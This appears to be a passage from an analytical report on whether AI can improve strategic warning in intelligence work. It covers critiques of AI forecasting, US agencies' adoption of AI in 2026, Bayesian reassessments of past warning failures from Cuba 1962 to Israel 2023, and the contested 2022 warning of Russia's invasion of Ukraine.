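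The simulation in the third phase would run tens of thousands of times to find different ways a war might start, and would learn partly from synthetic data, artificial cases made to resemble real ones. Many runs give a precise answer, but not necessarily a correct one. If war breaks out in 12% of 10,000 runs, the error from chance is about a third of a percentage point. But if the programmers have misjudged how much a leader minds losing soldiers, the true figure could be 3% or 40%, and more runs won't reveal the mistake. Synthetic data has the same weakness, because it can contain only what its makers already believe about how wars begin. According to the paper, this phase must wait for a "standard model of conflict" as dependable as the physics of atoms, which is a very demanding condition.

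### Missing data and the pull of precedent

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, thinks AI will not end strategic surprise. He argues this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), published in the journal *International Security*, and in a shorter essay for Lawfare, *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026). He still wants governments to adopt AI as fast as possible, and expects it to improve short-term political forecasting.

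Several of his objections are about data. AI systems can have far more data than they need and still lack the piece that matters, because targets such as North Korea are hard to spy on and because laws and secrecy rules keep some data out of reach. Rivals also plant false evidence, which AI makes easier to produce.

A better model could find public information that analysts have overlooked, and there may be a lot of it, but it can't read a document that nobody has stolen. The Hoover Institution notes that the Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1 shocked Washington in January 2025, even though papers, patents and business activity had pointed to it for months. Secrecy rules are a separate issue, since governments could change them without any new technology. It is hard to say whether AI gives more help to forgers or to the analysts trying to catch them. A model can check a suspicious report against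 thousands of others, but a forger can use a similar model to test the fake before releasing it.

Brenner also warns against systems that learn only from the past. In 1962, American U-2 spy planes stayed away from Cuba for 38 days while officials argued about the dangers of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that Moscow had not put offensive missiles there, reasoning that it had never done anything of the kind. Brenner thinks a system trained on history would tend to make the same mistake.

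An AI might repeat the mistake, but people made it first, and a statistician would have known how to avoid the worst of it. Laplace's rule of thumb gives an event that has never happened in n opportunities a chance of 1/(n + 2) at the next one. If Moscow had passed up 20 earlier chances to send missiles abroad, the rule would give about 5%, which is enough to justify a reconnaissance flight. A language model can do more than count precedents. It can read about a new situation and reason about what each side stands to gain. Better models could therefore remove much of this objection, but not all of it, because what they know about how leaders behave still comes from the past, as it does for human analysts.

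### Closed minds and competing machines

Other objections concern the people who receive forecasts. In 1973, the head of Israeli military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. In 1941, senior American officers refused to play a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. Brenner's most recent example is President Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz.

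Brenner is right that a more accurate model wouldn't have changed these minds by itself. Quick, easy-to-run simulation could help in a case like Pearl Harbor, because a junior officer could run the forbidden game overnight, but a senior officer would still have to take the result seriously. The CIA has taken a step in this direction. Smith and VanderVeen's *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* describes a research project with the investment firm In-Q-Tel in which people play open-ended war games with or against characters run by language models.

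Users can also trust AI too much. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* (2026), warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025) similarly warns that systems that overlook or mislabel key data could be "worse than useless" if they gave leaders false confidence. As models improve, they may well become more accurate, which would reduce the harm from excessive trust, but also write more persuasively, which would increase it.

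Brenner expects artificial general intelligence, AI as capable as people in all areas, to make this worse. He thinks it would have humanlike biases and defend its opinions well, but Balakrishnan and colleagues think generative AI is less prone to human biases. Scored forecasts could help settle the disagreement. If a machine always underrates weak attackers, its users will eventually see this in its record and can adjust.

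Brenner adds that governments will have many AI systems, which will disagree. Disagreement can be useful when the forecasts are averaged. Suppose one model gives an invasion a 20% chance and another gives it 60%, for a combined forecast of 40%. If the invasion happens, the models' Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the combined forecast scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the models average 0.20 and the combined forecast scores 0.16. The combined forecast is better than the models' average score by 0.04 in both cases, and in general the gain equals the variance of the forecasts.

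His worry about consensus, which he thinks would make surprise more likely, is better founded. Models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Better models wouldn't necessarily fix this. Agencies would need models that differ in their data or methods, as envisaged in the second phase of the SCSP and CETaS plan.

### Whether the future can have odds

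Brenner's last objection is that the future itself is contingent. He cites Lorenz on the weather and adds, much as Jervis did, that governments react to each other.

No model could remove this limit, and it may be stricter than the earlier Lorenz calculation suggested. In that calculation, each tenfold improvement in measurement extended the forecast by the same amount. Palmer (2024), a climate physicist, describes in *Physics Today* how the equations of fluid motion seem to rule out prediction beyond a fixed horizon, however small the initial uncertainty. This can happen if smaller errors grow faster. If the first improvement adds four days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches eight days. Nobody knows whether politics has such a horizon, or where it would lie.

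An undetermined outcome, such as whether it will rain, can still have useful odds. Even for a March day too far ahead to forecast, meteorologists can give the share of past March days on which it rained. Brenner ends by calling AI a "probability generator" facing a future that is "not amenable to probabilistic quantification", which can't be right if taken literally. He also writes that warnings "will remain probabilistic", and he expects AI to improve political forecasting. It is hard to see how it could if political events had no odds to estimate.

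His comparison with a casino suggests a more reasonable meaning. Anyone can work out the odds at roulette by counting the slots on the wheel, but politics has no such fixed list of outcomes. A warning question can supply one, though, because China will either blockade Taiwan by the end of next year or it won't. The forecaster still has to estimate the odds, but the Canadian intelligence analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied did this with very good calibration.

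The objection still has some force in two situations. First, nobody can estimate the odds of an event that nobody has thought of. Software that generates scenarios may reduce the number of such events, but it can't show that none remain. Second, some events, such as nuclear war, are so rare that there is hardly any record to check a forecast against, so an estimate of 1% may be no better founded than one of 0.1% or 5%. A forecaster should then give a range rather than no figure at all, because a government still has to decide how much to spend on preparing, and that decision implies a view of the odds.

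Brenner's concession about short-term forecasting is also narrower than it sounds, because the improvements he values are of "hours and days", the lead times of tactical and operational warning. Whether AI can add months has to be tested, and he offers no test results.

### What agencies had adopted by late 2026

American agencies are adopting AI quickly. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to speed up. It gave them 120 days to update their purchasing rules so that they could bring in advanced models rapidly, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The CIA then reorganized its digital directorate and opened an office to deal with companies, Elodie Collins (2026) reported in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace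 AI*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, planned a new AI center, to be fully running by January 2027. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expected AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

The CIA has been the most specific about using AI for analysis. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that no person helped write it, and that Ellis expected AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), these tools would draft key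 judgments, edit, check drafts against the agency's standards and flag trends for people to review. Ellis said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts."

Flagging trends is close to the indicator tracking that the SCSP and CETaS report recommends, and the report mentions that the CIA has also tried using AI to anticipate foreign leaders' decisions. But Ellis did not mention warning or describe anything like the report's shared conflict data or simulation. An article in The Cipher Brief, *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, calls lists of AI projects "technocratic, not strategic". For warning, the more serious gap is that Ellis's list of tasks omits estimating how likely a rival is to attack.

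## What inquiries into past warning failures found

Past surprises give some idea of how much a machine that weighed evidence perfectly could add to warning. For each one, we can ask what probability a perfect analyst would have given the event, using the information then in the files. If that probability is close to the real analysts' estimate, they lacked facts or the rival had not yet decided. If it is much higher, they reasoned badly or somebody refused to believe them.

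Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, makes a similar distinction between two senses of intelligence failure. In the first, an estimate doesn't match what later comes to light. In the second, analysts do worse than one could fairly expect with what they had. Jervis complains that inquiries tend to reason backwards and treat a wrong estimate as proof of bad work. The same danger applies to any guess about what a perfect analyst would have said, because whoever makes the guess already knows the outcome.

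### Cuba, 1962

On September 19, 1962, the American intelligence agencies agreed in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) that the Soviet Union was sending so many arms to Cuba to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They wrote that medium-range missiles on the island would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". They thought a submarine base was more likely. The missiles had begun arriving earlier that month, and a U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on October 14.

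The analysts knew about the build-up but had no good report of missiles. About 70 ships had brought weapons and construction equipment since mid-July, three to four times the total for the first half of the year. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Sherman Kent (1964) defended the estimate, which his office at the CIA had produced. He thought two or three reports from observers in Cuba should have "stopped the clock", but that none of them had arrived by September 19. A CIA memorandum written that November mentions only one sign from before late July, an intercepted personal message to a Russian in Cuba who had once been at a missile test range.

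False reports also made the real signs harder to pick out. CIA director John McCone told President Kennedy, in a letter the agency later published, that false reports of missiles in Cuba had been coming in for two years. His staff reviewed about 3,500 reports from agents and refugees and found eight that were reasonably valid signs of the real missiles.

Some of what the analysts thought they knew was wrong. They expected missile bases to need a "conspicuously larger" Soviet presence than the 4,000 or so personnel they believed were in Cuba. Amy Zegart points out in an essay for the Hoover Institution (2012) that there were 41,900, which American intelligence didn't discover for another 25 years, so the analysts missed the warning sign they had chosen. The precedent they relied on was also false, because Moscow had secretly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany for a few months in 1959.

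The analysts also made mistakes that a lack of information doesn't excuse. They had decided that Moscow wanted to deter an American attack, but Kent admits they didn't ask whether long-range missiles might deter it better. Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the crisis, considers this failure to appreciate Moscow's defensive motives the main cause of the error. In *The Perils of Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, Michael Douglas Smith (2007) adds that the analysts assumed Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro, and apparently never tested that assumption.

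Kent explained the failure by saying that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake", and that no method can foresee when an enemy is about to make a dramatically wrong decision. Zegart finds it odd to blame the enemy for being unpredictable, since warning analysts are supposed to look hardest at whatever breaks the pattern. She is right about that, but examining an anomaly closely doesn't reveal what it means.

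It seems a perfect analyst could have put the chance that missiles were on the way anywhere from 10 to 20%. The rule of thumb applied to Soviet precedents in the previous section gave about 5%. If a build-up this large was three times as likely with missiles on the way as without them, the figure rises to about 14%. McCone thought missiles were likely as early as August. A comment in the State Department's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, part of his exchange of cables with headquarters, argues that a Cuban base would give Moscow such a strong bargaining position elsewhere that it "might take an unexpected risk". This was a good argument and McCone turned out to be right, but he had no evidence that the others lacked, so his success doesn't prove that they should have been as confident as he was.

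The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that reviewed the affair for Kennedy, criticized the shortage of U-2 flights that September. Officials worried that Cuba's new anti-aircraft missiles might bring down a plane. On September 10 the secretary of state objected to a long flight around and over the island, so the CIA broke it into four shorter ones. Bad weather then delayed these, and the next successful flight didn't take off until September 26. The board blamed the mistaken estimate on thin coverage of Cuba, analysts' rigid view that Moscow wouldn't take the risk, and a lack of imagination in reading the signs. It also noted that the estimate included a caution that the possibility of missiles needed careful examination, but that its conclusions omitted this.

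Kent doubted that anything he could honestly have written by early October would have moved the government to "crash action". But a reconnaissance flight was a much smaller step, and a stated risk of one in seven might have hurried the officials who approved flights. On October 4, they were still asking for a study of alternatives. McCone thought the delay did no real harm, because photographs taken before about October 17 would not have justified action that needed allied support.

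### Afghanistan, 1979

Douglas MacEachin's *Predicting the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan* (2007), a study for the CIA, compares what American agencies reported in 1979 with Soviet records released much later. MacEachin was one of the officials called in that December to work on the last warnings.

Afghanistan's communist government was losing ground to a Muslim rebellion, and by mid-October its army had seen five major mutinies in eight months. American intelligence had been watching Soviet airborne and motorized divisions near the border since the first mutiny. On September 14, the CIA's director warned President Carter that Soviet leaders "may be on the threshold of a decision" to send in their own forces, though probably in small steps. Two weeks later the intelligence agencies concluded, without dissent, that Moscow would sooner abandon the Afghan communists than accept the consequences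 of a large-scale invasion, which would include an open-ended war in rugged country and damage to Soviet relations with the West and the Muslim world.

Soviet leaders had used much the same reasoning. The Politburo, the ruling committee in Moscow, met in March to discuss the first mutiny. Several members insisted on the first day that they could not lose Afghanistan, but the next day they ruled out sending troops because it would mean fighting the Afghan people and wrecking détente with the United States. A spy in the room would have reported a firm decision against sending troops. The Politburo did not approve the invasion until December 12, so for most of the year spies could not have discovered a decision to invade.

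MacEachin's CIA study does find errors of inference. The September memorandum discussed Moscow's motives at length but left out most of what the agencies had seen Soviet troops doing. Analysts also assumed that a real invasion would take more than the five divisions based nearby, and reported no sign of preparations on that scale. By December 28, about 30,000 invading troops were in Afghanistan or on their way there. As with the Soviet presence in Cuba, the analysts had decided in advance how big the warning sign would be.

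By December analysts had much better evidence. A second Soviet airborne battalion reached the air base at Bagram, near Kabul, followed by a motorized battalion with artillery. At a special meeting on December 11, most of the senior analysts thought these units were there to guard Soviet personnel. A few disagreed because the motorized battalion had brought anti-aircraft guns. The rebels had no aircraft, so the guns could only be meant for use against Afghanistan's own air force.

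This was a clever observation, but only modest evidence of an invasion. Suppose the analysts had thought an invasion 25% likely, and that a battalion would bring such guns in 90% of invasions and in 50% of guard missions, because they were part of its normal equipment. Seeing the guns should then have raised the probability of an invasion to about 38%. Four days later, two divisions near the border appeared to be at full strength and one was leaving its base, while helicopters and bombers gathered at nearby airfields. A perfect analyst would probably then have put the probability at 80% or higher.

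Most of the real analysts still expected a gradual reinforcement. In their alert of December 19, they called "further augmentation" likely soon and mentioned that something much larger might be under way. On December 22, the head of the National Security Agency telephoned the White House to say there was "no doubt" that a major intervention would start within 72 hours. The main airlift began two days later.

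In September the probability of an invasion was much lower, perhaps 20 to 30%. The same Soviet units had become active in March and again from late August, and had returned to barracks at the beginning of October. Carter's national security adviser told him on September 19 that an invasion was becoming more probable, so disbelief at the top was not the main problem. An older internal assessment, the CIA's *A Review of Intelligence Performance in Afghanistan*, was kinder to the analysts. It concluded that they had reported events in "a professional manner" and stressed how hard it was to collect information on two secretive societies. Both accounts can be true, because the analysts described each troop movement well but were poor at judging what the movements meant together.

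### Iran, 1978–79

In the spring of 1979, Jervis wrote a postmortem for the CIA on the fall of the Shah. The agency had assured officials in August 1978 that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "pre-revolutionary" situation, and the Shah fled the following January.

By that August, American analysts had seen months of spreading riots. But the Shah had a large, well-equipped army and a feared secret police, and he had crushed serious unrest in 1963. The analysts didn't know that he had cancer, and they had few sources in the religious opposition. They also assumed that he would crack down hard if he was in real danger, so they took his restraint as a sign that things were under control. Events could hardly disprove this belief until it was too late for a correction to help. Jervis finds the same fault in much intelligence work, where analysts rely on beliefs they have not put in testable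 form.

Jervis rejects the common explanation that the failure happened because the CIA got most of its information from the Shah's secret police. He thinks better analysis would have made the agency less sure that the Shah would survive, but would not have led it to predict his fall. That seems right for the late summer of 1978. Most rulers with loyal armies survive a year of riots, so even a 20% chance of his fall would have been a bold forecast. The Shah's odds were much worse by November 9, when the American ambassador sent Washington a cable titled "Thinking the Unthinkable". The Shah left Iran about ten weeks later.

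Jervis also doubts that earlier warning would have helped. Outsiders could do little about the forces driving the revolution, and Carter's government was so divided that it might not have agreed on a policy.

### Iraq's weapons, 2002

The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 concerned a secret, namely whether Saddam Hussein had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programs. The agencies judged that he had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted his nuclear program. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

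Much of the evidence was old. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had hidden a nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War and had obstructed inspectors until they left in 1998. The newer evidence was poor. An informant code-named Curveball, whom American analysts knew only through German reports, made up a story about mobile laboratories for germ weapons. Most agencies thought that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, but Department of Energy experts thought they were better suited to rockets. The United States had no well-placed source in Baghdad. Jervis notes that it might have had one if it had made recruiting sources a priority in the 1990s.

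The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that analysts had overstated most of the main judgments in the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programs, or lacked the evidence for them. A presidential commission was equally harsh a year later. The estimate also gave doubts too little prominence. Friedman and Zeckhauser count 42 opening paragraphs supporting the main conclusions, followed by a two-paragraph box in which dissenters questioned the case for a nuclear program.

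Jervis agrees that the analysts made significant errors, but he thinks correcting those errors would only have made them less certain, without changing their conclusions. At several points, he argues, those conclusions explained the available information better than the ones that turned out to be correct. He also rejects the common view that pressure from the Bush administration explains the errors, and thinks it unlikely that any estimate that reflected the evidence would have stopped the war.

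Less certainty would still have been an improvement. If the agencies were in effect 95% sure that Iraq had active programs, their Brier score on that question was 0.90, close to the worst possible. At 75% it would have been 0.56. They would have judged the wrong outcome more likely in either case, but at 75% readers would have known that there was a one-in-four chance of finding no active programs. On the nuclear program alone, where the evidence was weakest, a perfect analyst might well have gone below 50%.

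The agencies also missed a chance to change their minds. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the invasion in March 2003. If the inspectors had a 60% chance of finding any weapons that existed, their failure to find them should have lowered an 80% probability that Iraq had weapons to about 62%. Analysts who expect deception have trouble reasoning this way, because inspectors would find nothing whether a government had hidden its weapons well or had none. Jervis counts this neglect of missing evidence among the most common faults of both intelligence work and criticism of it.

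### Israel, 1973 and 2023

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the surprise for the Israeli government, blamed an entrenched theory known as "the Concept". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it could strike Israel's air bases, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The head of military intelligence stuck to this theory and kept rating war as unlikely.

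Plenty of evidence contradicted him. King Hussein of Jordan had warned the prime minister in person on September 25. A junior officer had written on October 1 that Egypt's big military exercise might be cover for an attack. On October 4 and 5, Soviet advisers' families left Egypt and Syria in a hurry, which an exercise could hardly explain. By the evening of October 5, a perfect analyst would surely have put the probability of war above 50%.

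But Israel had been through an expensive false alarm that spring. Egypt appeared to be preparing for war, and Israel's army went on alert and called up some reserves, but Egypt did not attack. The intelligence chief had been right to rate war as unlikely then, which helps explain why he trusted the Concept in October.

Fifty years later the Israeli army had something closer to the enemy's actual orders. Its inquiries, published in February 2025, found that it had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass assault from Gaza well before October 7, 2023, and had treated it as unrealistic. Officers believed that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas could manage a limited raid at most. During the night before the attack they noticed several odd signs, including dozens of Hamas phones switching to Israeli SIM cards, which had happened before without an attack. They discussed the signs and decided that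 an attack was not imminent.

Having the plan was not enough reason to expect the attack, because armies and militant groups draw up many plans they never use, and the document gave no date. With the plan and the night's signs together, a fair probability for the next day may have been only 10 or 20%. The army's mistake was to treat the assault as beyond Hamas's ability, which kept its estimate near zero whatever signs came in. Even a 10% chance would have justified a few extra battalions and some helicopters on alert.

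### How postmortems mislead

Hindsight makes signs look clearer than they were. Kennedy's board attached a list of 35 indicators to its report on Cuba, but conceded that hindsight is easier than foresight. McCone counted eight good ones and Kent two or three, although both were looking at the same files and already knew the outcome.

Max Holland's *The Politics of Postmortems* compares four secret reviews of the CIA's performance over Cuba and concludes that their findings depended on who wrote each one, when, and for whom. Two internal reviews roughly agreed about what had happened. A third, which the agencies wrote together, glossed over the gap in the photographs, for which the White House and the State Department were largely responsible. The fourth, by Kennedy's board, blamed the CIA alone.

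Whether people call intelligence a failure often depends on how events turned out. Zegart thinks people remember the Cuban missile crisis as an intelligence success because it ended well. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* argues that the CIA anticipated the Soviet collapse quite well, but that critics assumed intelligence had failed because American policy had bet on Mikhail Gorbachev and lost.

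The more serious problem is that nobody investigates the years without a warning failure, which is also true of the literature on surprise attacks. Kent wrote that formal estimates had correctly called a foreign government's next move in "hundreds of cases". He offered no list, and many of those calls were probably easy, but without some such count we can learn very little from a single miss. Suppose Kent's office had named 20 dangers a year and correctly given each of them a 5% chance. On average, one of them would have happened each year, making 15 surprises over Kent's 15 years in the job without any error in the analysis.

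Warning signs also have to be counted in the crises that passed without an attack. Suppose that 5% of crises end in an attack, and that a sign appears before 80% of attacks but also in 40% of the crises that pass quietly. Investigators who looked at ten surprise attacks would find the sign before about eight of them and wonder how anyone could have missed it. But an analyst who saw the sign during a crisis would be right to put the chance of attack at less than 10%. The Soviet alerts before December 1979, Egypt's preparations in the spring of 1973 and the earlier SIM cards in Gaza were all signs that came to nothing, and they are rarely mentioned more than briefly.

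Jervis recognizes this difficulty, which social scientists call searching on the dependent variable. He thinks, reasonably, that studies of failure can still show how people went astray, and that comparisons within a case can make a causal claim plausible. MacEachin didn't need to study quiet years to show that the September memorandum left out the troop movements. But he couldn't show that including troop movements in every such memorandum would have improved the agencies' record, because it might also have produced several false alarms. Jervis is less cautious when he writes that there is "no reason to believe" that failures have become rarer. By his own account nobody can work out how often they occur, so there is no good reason to believe the opposite either.

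These biases push in different directions. Hindsight makes events look more predictable than they were. Studying only failures makes analysts look worse than they are, which can persuade people that prediction is hopeless. Officials who defend their own estimates, as Kent did, have a strong incentive to say that nobody could have foreseen the event.

### What better inference could have changed

The table gives rough estimates of the probability that the evidence in each case would have justified. For Iraq, this is the probability that the agencies were wrong. Others could reasonably put most of these estimates at least ten percentage points higher or lower.

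| Case | What most analysts thought | Fair probability of what happened | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, September 1962 | Missiles highly unlikely | 10–20% | Missing facts |
| Afghanistan, September 1979 | Large invasion unlikely | 20–30% | Moscow had not decided |
| Afghanistan, December 15, 1979 | Gradual reinforcement | Over 80% | Poor inference |
| Iran, August 1978 | The Shah would survive | 10–20% | Missing facts, events still open |
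| Iraq, October 2002 | Weapons programs almost certain | 20–30% | Missing facts |
| Israel, October 5, 1973 | War unlikely | Over 50% | Poor inference, disbelief |
| Israel, night of October 6, 2023 | No imminent attack | 10–20% | Disbelief |

With better inference alone, analysts would have put the probability of what actually happened above 50% in only two of the six episodes, Afghanistan and the 1973 war, and only in the last days before each attack. In Cuba, and in Israel in 2023, they would have seen a modest danger instead of dismissing it, which was enough to justify a reconnaissance flight or a stronger guard on the border. In the Iran and Iraq cases, better inference would mainly have made the agencies less confident, and if Jervis is right, neither government policy nor the outcome would have been very different.

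A system that weighed evidence perfectly might therefore have led to better precautions in four of the six episodes. Five of the episodes involved a coming event, but the system could not have rated any of those events as likely three months beforehand.

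## Ukraine in 2022: a correct warning that most recipients rejected

By October 2021, months before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, American and British intelligence saw an attack on Kyiv as a real possibility. In November the director of the CIA told President Biden that he expected it. Most of the governments that the two countries warned, including Ukraine's, didn't believe them.

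The fullest account is a Guardian investigation from February 2026, which the Taipei Times reprinted. It is based on interviews with more than 100 insiders in Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe. Many spoke anonymously. All of them knew the outcome by then, so they may remember being more certain than they were at the time.

### From the first build-up to the invasion

In the spring of 2021, Russian troops gathered near Ukraine and in Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014. American intelligence suggested that Vladimir Putin might use a speech on April 21 to make the case for military action. A week before the speech, Biden called him and proposed a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and the next day the Russian army announced that its exercises were over. Nobody could tell whether the warning had been a false alarm or had helped avert military action.

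A second build-up began in September. In the spring, the Americans had thought that Russia might annex the Donbas, the eastern region where it had backed separatists since 2014, or at most fight its way from there to Crimea. The new intelligence indicated that the target was Kyiv. In November Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, a former ambassador to Moscow, to warn Putin of the consequences of an invasion. Putin would talk only by telephone. He ignored the warning and complained about an American warship whose missiles could reach him in minutes. Burns also had three combative meetings with Putin's top security officials. When he got home, Biden asked him whether Putin was going to invade, and Burns said yes.

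The American government as a whole was more cautious. According to *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in December that Putin had not yet decided, and most American officials still thought so in January. By then the two services had a fairly clear picture of the plan. In early January they learned that troops would attack from several directions, including Belarus, that airborne forces would land at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv, and that Russia meant to assassinate President Volodymyr Zelensky.

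They were less accurate about the date. Officials thought an attack on January 20 likely, Biden told allies that it could come on February 16, and other sources expected it before the Winter Olympics ended on February 20. These dates were between four days and five weeks too early. Errors of this size hardly matter for strategic warning, except that each predicted date that passes without an attack makes the next warning harder to believe.

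### Telling allies and the public

In mid-November, Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, told the intelligence chiefs of NATO's members that there was a real chance of a massive invasion. Most of them were skeptical, and some feared that a strong response would provoke the attack. Biden then ordered his staff to share as much intelligence as they could with allies and to declassify some of it. Each agency could object to a release that might expose its sources. One European official remembered hearing secrets in a classified briefing and reading them in *The New York Times* a few hours later.

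The US Army War College monograph *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) finds that the disclosures were meant to discredit in advance Russia's excuses for war, unite the allies behind Ukraine, and reassure NATO's eastern members. Washington also hoped to deter Putin but failed. Jones warns that every declassified report shows a rival which person or organization the United States is watching, so the rival can tighten its security.

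The disclosures helped NATO respond quickly and together once the war began. Gustafson and his co-authors think the early notice also strengthened the arguments in London and Washington for sending weapons, including the anti-tank missiles that Ukraine used effectively.

### What gave the plan away

There was plenty of evidence that Russia could invade, and much of it was public. Commercial satellites photographed tens of thousands of troops near the border. Units that had gone to Belarus for an exercise in September stayed there with large stocks of ammunition, and Russia moved medical supplies, including blood, toward Ukraine. Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated that Russia would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision. These preparations did not rule out a bluff, since a convincing one would also need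 real troops.

Evidence of intention was scarcer and mostly secret. Two of the Guardian's sources cited intercepts from the Main Operations Directorate, the small unit of the Russian general staff that drafts war plans. The Americans also saw detailed Russian plans for governing Ukraine after an invasion, including lists of people to intern or execute and people to put in charge. The journalist Bob Woodward has written about a human source in the Kremlin, but people who saw the intelligence said much of the most important material came from satellites and intercepted communications.

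These secret preparations were probably better evidence than the troops. A government that is bluffing wants its rival to see the threat, and it gains little by secretly choosing whom to arrest after a victory. If an analyst who has seen only the troops puts the probability of a full-scale invasion at 20%, and such plans are ten times as likely to exist before a real invasion as during a bluff, finding them should raise the probability to about 71%. But the plans would not have been convincing without the troops. Israel had Hamas's plan before October 2023, but much less evidence that Hamas was about to carry it out.

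The CIA estimated that only a handful of civilian officials in Moscow knew the details of the invasion plan until very late. Two Russian sources said that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was not among them, and neither was Dmitry Kozak, the Kremlin official who handled Ukraine. Kozak didn't realize an invasion was coming until February 21, the day Putin gathered his security council in front of television cameras, and even then he didn't know how large it would be. A spy in Lavrov's office might have reported in good faith that there would be no war. But an invasion on this scale requires work by many people who don't know its purpose, and one American official said that "enough things had to happen that it was very difficult to hide."

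It is less clear when Putin decided to invade. Some CIA analysts later concluded that he had most likely decided in the first half of 2020, although the agency never established this. Gustafson and his co-authors accept the assessment American officials made at the time, that he would not decide until the last minute. If the CIA analysts are right, the invasion was a secret for more than 18 months, and a perfect spy could have reported it as nearly certain. If he decided late, it remained partly a mystery, and even someone who knew his mind in December 2021 could have given only a high probability. The evidence released so far does not settle the question. In either case, planning began long before the attack. Gustafson and his co-authors cite a British official's finding from the 1980s that planning and training for an attack may last up to a year, while the final deployment can be quite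 short. A government that can find out what a rival's military planners are doing may therefore get many months of warning, instead of the weeks it would get by watching only the border.

### Why the allies disagreed

France and Germany accepted the American troop counts. "We differed in our analysis of what was in Putin's head," said Étienne de Poncins, then the French ambassador in Kyiv. French and German intelligence services thought the build-up was a bluff to pressure Ukraine, largely because they expected an invasion to fail.

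They had good reasons to expect that. A Western service had obtained Russian estimates that only 10% of Ukrainians would fight. That was still about 4 million people, and the Europeans didn't believe that the force on the border could cope with so many. French military intelligence thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. It was right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Putin expected it too. American analysts made the same mistake about Japan in 1941 and about the Tet offensive.

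Poland had good sources in Belarus, but what it learned there led it to the wrong conclusion. The Russian troops there, who were supposed to take Kyiv, seemed to be mostly new recruits short of fuel, ammunition and training. Polish intelligence reasonably concluded that such a force could not occupy a country, so it assumed the troops were a diversion from a smaller attack in the Donbas. It changed its mind only in the last two weeks before the invasion, partly because of new intelligence about the same troops.

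Allies also doubted the warning because they remembered Iraq. One European foreign minister told the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, that he or she was old enough to remember 2003 and had believed the Americans then. The Americans and British often hid where their most sensitive evidence came from, so allies had to take it on trust. This distrust is reasonable up to a point. If the analyst in the earlier example, who starts at 20%, thinks Washington is only twice as likely to issue such a warning when it is true as when it is false, the warning should raise the probability to 33%. That is far below 71%, but much too high to dismiss.

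Washington's record on Putin gave allies another reason for doubt. Omand (2024), in *Understanding Putin's Russia*, argues that Western intelligence had failed to foresee Putin's earlier aggression because it understood his motives poorly, and he treats the American and British forecast of 2022 as the exception. Omand once ran GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, so he is hardly hostile to the intelligence services. An ally looking at that record in December 2021 could not have known that the new warning would prove correct.

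### Kyiv's reasons

Ukraine had the most to lose and heard the warning early. The CIA and MI6 sent it memos at the end of October 2021. In mid-November the British defense secretary told Zelensky that an invasion was a matter of when, not if, and in January CIA director William Burns flew to Kyiv to brief him on Russia's plan. Zelensky still told Ukrainians that month not to listen to people who predicted war.

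Zelensky seems to have had two reasons for rejecting the warning, one about how likely an invasion was and the other about what a public alarm would do. He and his chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, thought that Russia preferred deniable pressure to open war. Yermak often spoke to Kozak, who could have reassured him sincerely. French and German officials were also telling Zelensky that the Americans were wrong. In the second week of February, border guards intercepted a Chechen commander in Belarus reporting that his men would soon be in Kyiv. According to a well-informed source, Zelensky heard the recording and remained unconvinced.

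His other worry was that talk of war would wreck the economy and empty the country, which he suspected was Putin's real aim. This would have been a serious concern even if he had thought an invasion 50% likely. Ukrainians disagree about whether his silence helped, and there is no way to test who is right. Some think it saved the country, because millions would otherwise have fled and left it to collapse. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded the armed forces, thinks it did Ukraine serious harm, because without martial law he could not legally move his troops.

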